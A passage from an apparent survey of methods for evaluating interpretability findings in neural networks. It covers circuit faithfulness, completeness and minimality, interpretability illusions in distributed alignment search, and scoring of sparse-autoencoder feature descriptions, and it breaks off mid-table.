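Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these patterns as logic gates. A and B form an OR gate, since either is enough. D and E form an AND gate, since the model needs both. Components whose contributions simply add up form what they call an ADDER. Ablation from the full model, or noising, finds AND and ADDER edges. Restoration to the ablated model, or denoising, finds OR and ADDER edges. Running both therefore sorts the edges:

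- edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates;
- edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates;
- edges that both find belong to ADDERs.

In the toy model this gives the right answer: A and B form an OR gate, and C simply adds its −1.

The combined method runs both tests inside an existing search. In ACDC, it measures each edge's effect in both directions before deciding whether to delete the edge. Chen and colleagues tried it with ACDC, EAP and a third method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, comparing circuits of equal size. Removing the combined method's circuit from the network did more damage than removing the noising circuit, which suggests that the combined method left fewer backups outside its circuit. Its circuits also varied less between random seeds, and they reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits did.

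There is some evidence that the gates reflect real structure in the model. On the IOI task, the edges into an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually combined different functions. Removing a second edge also did much more further damage at ADDER gates than at AND gates, where it did little.

The sorting is still rough. It assumes that noising and denoising should find equally many edges, and if one finds far more, some ADDER edges are mislabeled. It also mislabels combinations outside the three types. If two components affect the output only when exactly one of them is running, both tests register a change and the method labels them additive.

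Integrated gradients also offer a partial solution. Let a, b and c measure how far toy heads A, B and C are switched on, from 0 to 1, and write the logit difference smoothly as 4(a + b − ab) − c. With everything on, the gradient for A is 4(1 − b) = 0, so EAP misses A just as exact patching does. If all three heads are switched on together gradually, the gradient averages 2 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. These add up to 3, the full model's logit difference. With only five blends, A and B would each get 1.6, still ahead of C. The approximation can therefore credit backup heads that exact patching scores at zero.

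Backups also exist inside a single attention head. A head assigns a score to each earlier position in the text, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin and colleagues consider weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0, for an output of 1. If a researcher ablates the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores changes it. They call this attention self-repair and show that it also makes the gradient vanish. If s is a position's weight and g the effect of that weight on the output, the gradient for the score at position j is

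sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

which is zero when every position with a substantial weight has the same effect. During the backward pass, GIM uses a flatter version of the weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the gradient for the first score would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08.

### Testing a description in words

The same kind of intervention can test a verbal explanation of a neuron. If the explanation is "French cities", a researcher can take a prompt that depends on the concept, such as "Lyon is a city in", and replace the neuron's activation with its value on "Munich is a city in". If the neuron represents the concept and the model uses it for this prompt, the answer should shift from France towards Germany.

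*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons did badly in causal tests. A search that rewards only correlation could therefore fill an explanation with neurons that don't contribute to the task.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Other neurons may carry the same information, in which case changing only one will have as little effect as ablating A in the toy model, even if its description is right. Changing all the neurons with similar descriptions at once would be a fairer test.

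### Searching for a direction

Information in a network often lies along a direction that cuts across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions by training. It learns a direction v such that swapping only the part of an activation that lies along v changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. If h is the original activation, h′ the partner's and v has length 1, the patched activation is

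h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

There are infinitely many directions to choose from, and the training rewards those with the right effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how the training can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Its example is a network that copies a number x to its output. The hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third value.

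We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2. If the original input is 1 and the partner's is 5, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it does when we patch the third value. This happens because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction adds part of that difference to the dormant value, which affects the output.

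Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the network carries a signal for whether the answer is the first or second name. They used DAS to look for that signal in the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Patching in the signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model answer John. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, John's logit is higher on average.

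| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the MLP direction has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot reach the output is removed. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model instead. All three kinds of patch work in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and using other methods to check any that are found.

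### Is it an illusion?

Some of the developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. When they applied the removal test to the copying network's third value, which plainly carries the input to the output, only 20% of its effect survived.

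That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it keeps the full effect. The remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction does too, so the copying network can't show that the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the network's labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

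Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They think the search failed because the direction it found switches only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that moves the logit difference by almost half is important. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may have been trained only to produce one particular answer.

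The best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' argument is that when they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since the search succeeds even on an MLP that has learned nothing, its success can't be good evidence of what a trained MLP has learned.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes activates hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, with thresholds so high that no benchmark prompt activated them. They could then switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions had relied on them. When the pathways drove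 individual neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successful interventions on a task about "he" and "she".

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. On a grammar task, its figure was about 30% for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the most obvious directions. Their detector often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

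Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler warning sign, which is that part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. The copying network is linear, so the sum is exact. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 4, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −4 and the third value by 4, which add up to the whole activation's effect of 4. DAS, trained with a loss that always rewards a larger effect, selects the parts that move the output most in the desired direction. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, a single direction in the last activation before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation.

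When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the total effect, most of the excess disappeared. Their comparison also raises a doubt about the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered a success. That direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. It may well encode the position of the name, but the objective used to select it probably accounts for part of its measured effect.

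## The case for faithful, complete and minimal circuits

In the toy model, single ablations give no credit to A and B, and single restorations give none to D and E. One solution is to score a whole circuit instead of individual components, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit performs the model's task. The score reflects every interaction among the components that remain. It doesn't depend on how the circuit was found, so researchers can use it to compare circuits from any search.

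### Measuring faithfulness

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Their IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Later papers often use a ratio, which Mueller and colleagues write as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure such as the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full one. Other researchers average the KL divergence instead,

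KL(full model's output ‖ circuit's output)

so that a lower score is better.

In the toy model, m(N) is 3 and m(∅) is 0. The circuit {A} has a logit difference of 4, so f = 4/3 ≈ 1.33. Its logit difference is higher than the full model's because it lacks the suppressing head, C. The circuit {A, C} has f = 1.

Scores above 1 also occur in trained models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on a task learned from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

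### Two areas for two goals

Whether 1.33 is better or worse than 1 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes, sometimes in the same study: to find the components that help the model do the task, and to find every component with a sizeable effect, including those that hurt performance on it.

The benchmark therefore has two scores. Many search methods rank components by importance, and adding them in that order gives a circuit C_k for each proportion k of the network's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

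CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR and a CMD close to 0 are good. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. The table applies the same method to two rankings of the toy model's heads, starting from the empty circuit.

| Order of heads | f with 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
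| A, B, C | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| A, C, B | 0, 1.33, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The first ranking, which adds the suppressing head last, does better on CPR, while the second, which adds it early, does better on CMD. The first is the better guide for someone who wants to know what pushes the model towards "Mary", and the second is better for someone who wants the whole algorithm. However, finding B doesn't improve even the CMD score, because the curve has already reached 1.

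CPR and CMD both give most of their weight to very large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the network's edges take up half of the range of k, while those with less than 1% of the edges take up only a hundredth of it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) still reports both measures but adds versions that give small circuits more weight.

The weighting can determine which circuit scores better. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The standard model scored better on the area measure. The two models tied on the number of edges needed for 85% faithfulness, but the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer to reach 90% or 95%.

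### Completeness and minimality

The circuit {A, C} gets a perfect score without B. If we ablate A and C, the rest of the model still has a logit difference of 4.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test exposes this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and comparing them again. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without K. If K is {A, C}, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4.

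Their minimality test is for components that the circuit doesn't need. For every component v, there should be some subset K of the rest of the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. K is there because of backups: removing A from the toy model matters only if B has already gone. The next table applies all three tests to the toy model, with an extra head Z that does nothing. The last column takes the best K for each head and reports the lowest result.

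| Circuit | Fault | f | Largest incompleteness score | Lowest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C missing | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |
| A, B | C missing | 1.33 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C | B missing | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A, B, C, Z | Z unnecessary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Faithfulness catches the missing suppressor, only completeness catches the missing backup, and only minimality catches the idle head.

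Experiments on GPT-2 small show why a search should optimize for completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a naive IOI circuit without the backup or negative name movers. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so a search for the smallest gap would have chosen the naive one. But the naive circuit was less complete. It performed far worse than the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, from both.

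Testing completeness exhaustively is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each requires running both the circuit and the model on a set of sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still describes completeness as computationally intractable. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up the most damaging subset one head at a time. Their circuit passed the first two tests, but the greedy search found subsets with incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The naive circuit did about as badly. The field's best-known circuit is therefore incomplete by its discoverers' hardest test, and they could not say what was missing because the subsets mixed heads with different functions.

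A cheaper check is to remove the entire circuit once. Arora and colleagues score what is left as a ratio,

(m(everything outside C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

which should be 0. In the toy model, {A, C} gets 1.33. Chen and colleagues also use a single removal, on the grounds that a small sample of subsets may give unreliable results.

Removing the whole circuit at once can still miss a backup, though. Suppose head B backs up head A, and both depend on a third head, X. The circuit {A, X} is faithful, and removing it also disables B, so the circuit looks complete. We detect B only if we remove A and leave X in place.

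Scoring by a single removal can also reward a poor circuit. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains just one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that does best on the removal test contains every edge of the OR gates but just one from each AND gate, because removing one edge is enough to break an AND gate. A search that favours small circuits will therefore drop the backup edges in OR gates if it scores faithfulness, and all but one edge of each AND gate if it scores removal.

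*Sparse Transformer* reports results on both tests for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits gave the target word at least 95% of its original probability. Ablating the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less of its original value in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the model evidently had another route to the same word.

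### What the ablation does to the score

All of these scores depend on what replaces the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
- what value to put in their place;
- which token positions to ablate;
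- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

The published IOI circuit consists of edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues came closest to testing the original hypothesis when they ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, and the median score was then well over 100%. Resampling whole heads gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores were also higher when more sentences were used to calculate the mean.

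The order of the arithmetic also changed the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 4. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the circuit's percentage of the model's logit difference on each sentence first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives a substantially higher score.

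The circuit was also much less faithful on individual sentences than on average. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. A search can therefore reach an average of 100% with a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats this variation as less of a problem. It argues that agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of whether two algorithms are alike, since adding a correct edge can move the output further from the model's on that prompt.

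The Docstring circuit was just as sensitive to how it was tested. This circuit, found in a small attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead and found that the circuit scored much higher under mean ablation than under resampling. Scores dropped sharply when they counted only the token positions that the discoverers had specified, which suggests that important parts of the circuit's computation happen at other positions.

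They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, just as the choice of partner prompt does. On IOI, zero ablation destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit must include the components that work this out. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. A tiny transformer compiled from a known program is a clearer example. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and one edge carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves the edge's contribution unchanged, and a faithful circuit can omit the edge under resampling but not under zero ablation.

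Faithfulness depends on the ablation, but it isn't arbitrary, because the ablation is part of the task's definition and a circuit can be right for one well-defined task and wrong for another. However, scores of 87% under one ablation and 95% under another are not comparable, and a researcher can easily inflate the score by trying several ablations and reporting the best result.

### Testing circuits statistically

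Even with the ablation fixed, nothing in the score determines whether 87% is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced that judgement with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
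- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

They tested six circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of the four that people had found in trained models, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the independence and minimality tests. The Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, which completes a date range with a later year, failed all three.

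Even so, the published IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Beating random circuits of the same size is much easier. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outscored every one of 100 random edge sets.

Shi and colleagues could also delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those edges may be backups. The minimality test Shi and colleagues use removes one edge from an intact circuit, without first removing a set K as Wang and colleagues do. By this test, A and B would each be unnecessary in the toy model. But a circuit that left out either one would fail the independence test, because the rest of the model could still do the task, so no circuit for a model with backups can pass both tests.

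The passing results also call for some caution. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The ablation method caused difficulties here too. Ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with activations from partner prompts did more damage than ablating the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

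### Looking for the worst inputs

For a safety check, the prompts on which a circuit fails may matter more than its average performance. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such prompts for three published circuits. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 partner prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on all one million pairs.

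| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the worst IOI sentences were about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so objects outside it might produce equally bad results. In the worst Docstring cases, the partner prompt tended to have a parameter called "file", which the circuit predicted even though it wasn't in the original prompt.

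The Greater-Than circuit did better. Its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases, which paired a late year such as 94 with a partner ending in 01. These pairs should be the hardest, because the original allows very few answers and the partner allows almost any.

The IOI figures probably overstate the problem. In the original dataset, a sentence and its partner differed only in their names, but here they could also differ in the object and the place. By Miller and colleagues' argument, this is a different and harder task. The method is still useful for a search, which could try to lower the 99th percentile instead of the mean. No finite sample can put an upper bound on the single worst case with 95% confidence, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to do so for the 99th percentile.

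### Counterexamples to the three criteria

A circuit can pass all three of Wang and colleagues' tests and still contain parts that do nothing useful. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván imagine a model in which one node does the whole task, two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds the three outputs. Under zero ablation, removing either constant node makes the answer wrong, so both count as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. The full model is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, and so is the first node by itself.

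The example has other odd consequences. The circuit made up of the first node and +1 is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete. Treating the two constants as a single node makes the full model no longer minimal, although its computation hasn't changed. A search could therefore improve its minimality score just by dividing the network more finely.

Niels and Iván also question whether a circuit should have to include backups. Their own example has a backup that, like those in GPT-2 small, takes over only when someone ablates the main node. Leaving it out seems reasonable if the explanation is meant to describe what the model does on normal prompts, but it is essential for predicting what happens when someone edits or damages the model. The toy model's B is an easier case because it is always active.

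### Guarantees from formal verification

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to address both the bad inputs and the problems with minimality. A verifier is a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous range.

Hadad and colleagues guarantee that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's on a few images and on every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. They also guarantee that the circuit stays within δ whichever values replace the ablated components' activations, as long as the network could produce those values on some input in the range.

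Like ACDC, the search tests removals one at a time, but it keeps a removal only if the guarantee still holds. The table compares this search with one that checks only the sampled images. The figures are for the input guarantee, and each circuit covers a batch of three images.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold across the range | Average time for a proof-based search |
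|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

All the proof-based circuits hold across the range by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled searches took less than a second on average. When the guarantee covered replacement values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met it. But on the photographs, every method kept about 65 of the 72 components, so the proven circuits were nearly the entire network.

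Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

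| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

The second grade doesn't rule out the constants +1 and −1, but the third does. The third still allows more than one answer, because {2, 4} and {1} both match the network exactly and have no component in common. This is an extreme case of what *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness.

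Finding a circuit with a stronger grade of minimality normally takes more checks. For a network with n components, a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n checks and a locally minimal one up to about n². But if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single pass of n checks gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the two guarantees are combined, provided that the replacement values cover at least the same range as the inputs and include every mixture of activations from that range. It holds because the combined guarantee already covers every permitted replacement for an ablated component, including the value it would have had if it were running, so switching it back on creates no new case.

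One way to find the smallest faithful circuit is to look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Suppose a toy circuit counts as faithful if its logit difference is within 0.5 of the full model's. The minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, so the smallest faithful circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}.

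This is the same incomplete circuit as before, now with a proof that no smaller circuit would suffice. None of these guarantees requires completeness unless the definition of faithfulness includes it. However, the blocking sets contain the missing information, since {A, B} shows that A and B back each other up. A reader would learn more from the circuit and its blocking sets than from the circuit alone.

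*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset. This addresses instability, but a stable search could still return the same incomplete circuit every time.

The main limit on formal verification is network size. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 times as many. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Language models may also need a different kind of range, because most small changes to a word's vector don't correspond to any word, whereas every small change to a pixel gives another valid image.

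## The case for contrastive scores

Formal proofs are far too slow for a sparse autoencoder, which may have millions of features that each need a description. Supporters of contrastive scores therefore use a simpler test, judging a description by whether it separates the texts that activate a feature from those that don't.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this is also the more relevant test. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one context in 10,000, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero. A description that predicts whether the feature is active therefore accounts for most of that variation, even if it doesn't predict the exact values that simulation scoring requires.

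### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that use a language model as the scorer. In detection, the scorer reads the description and a short text, then answers whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. To make a wrongly marked example, EleutherAI takes a text that activates the feature and marks other tokens in it. A description that gives the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so both tests are worth running.

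A common score for either test is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

Others report AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a random positive above a random negative. On both measures, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, regardless of how rare the feature is or how large its activations are, so all features are on a common scale.

The tests are also cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 with models that don't reveal the probabilities of prompt tokens. Detection and fuzzing agreed with human ratings of 81 descriptions about as well as simulation did: the rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59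 for detection.

Scores that ignore activation strength lose information. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped its strong and middling activations. On yes-or-no scores, the correct description scored higher for at most 22 features. When the scorer had to rank three texts by activation, the correct description scored higher for all 80. The poor yes-or-no results were expected, since both descriptions pick out the same texts, but a search that uses these scores can't identify what makes a feature respond strongly.

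### Choosing the negatives

Suppose a feature is active on the names of French cities. We test three descriptions on ten texts that each name a different French city, one of them Paris. The random negatives are ordinary web texts that mention no European places. The near-miss negatives mention Berlin, Madrid and eight other European cities outside France. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a scorer that applies each description perfectly.

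| Description | Ten random negatives | Ten near-miss negatives | Ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| European places | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Paris | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

"Paris" does badly in every test because it misses nine of the ten positives. "European places" misses none, so only the near-miss negatives can show that it is too broad.

Using more random negatives hardly helps. Suppose a feature is active only on texts that name a French city, which are one in 10,000, while 20 in 10,000 name a European place of any kind. A test with 50 random negatives, the number used in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), has a 91% chance of including no European place outside France. Even with unlimited text, the description "European places" would have a balanced accuracy of 0.999, although the feature is active on only one in 20 of the texts that the description fits.

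A search can therefore raise its score by choosing vague descriptions. If the scorer fails to recognize one small French city, "French cities" falls to 0.95 against random negatives, and "European places" scores higher. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that overly broad explanations catch most activations but also predict many that don't happen, and that this gets worse as features become more specific. Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of negatives needed more work. Researchers still use random negatives, for example in *DECODE* (2026).

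Hard negatives are inactive texts that resemble the active ones, and researchers have found them in several ways:

- *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a text-embedding model to find the inactive texts closest in meaning to the active ones.
- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used inactive texts on which a feature with a similar direction was active.
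- *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) combined ten texts with no activation and ten in which the activation stayed below the threshold for counting as active.

The second method penalizes the shared labels that *Descriptive Collision* counted, since a description that fits two similar features will also match the other feature's texts. EleutherAI's software offers the embedding method as an option, according to its guide, *Automated Interpretability*. It can also show the model that writes the descriptions texts that don't activate the feature, so that the model can see what to exclude.

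Hard negatives test only the distinctions they contain. If the closest inactive texts are about American cities, they will show that the explanation "cities" is too broad, but not that "European places" is also too broad.

The test is even easier for a search to pass if the negatives are chosen using the description. In one test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated to the description. The description "Paris" would get a perfect score, because sentences about Paris activate the feature and sentences about gardening don't. The test would not reveal that the feature is also active on Lyon.

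### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four measures so that one can detect what another misses. Three concern when a feature is active, and the fourth tests the feature's effect on the model's output.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and the score compares the feature's activations on these with its activations on random texts:

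clarity = |2 · AUROC − 1|

Here AUROC is the chance that a written text activates the feature more than a random one does. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts with a range of activations. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the score compares texts rated 2 with texts rated 0, ignoring those rated 1.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It goes down the list of texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each step j, p is the share of texts so far that express the concept, and r is the share of all the concept's texts found so far:

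purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under one's belt" that was described as "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, because natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word. Its clarity was low, presumably because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothes. For the French-city feature, the description "Paris" would have high clarity, because texts written about Paris would all activate the feature, but lower purity, because many natural texts about Lyon and Marseille would activate it too.

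Puri and colleagues also tested descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. However, they had used *FADE* to improve the prompts that produced those descriptions, so for those descriptions the measures were partly an objective and not an independent validation.

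### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the metrics themselves. They define recall as the share of a neuron's active inputs that contain the described concept, and precision as the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron is active. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

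| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A search that maximized only recall could return "animal", or a description that fits every picture, while one that maximized only precision could return "dog".

The two tests turn this into a general check. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron and labels marking the inputs that contain it. The missing-labels test deletes half of those labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many labels as before, as if the description were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

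Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 metrics, using real units from vision and language models as well as idealized neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the percentages for real units.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
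|---|---|---|---|
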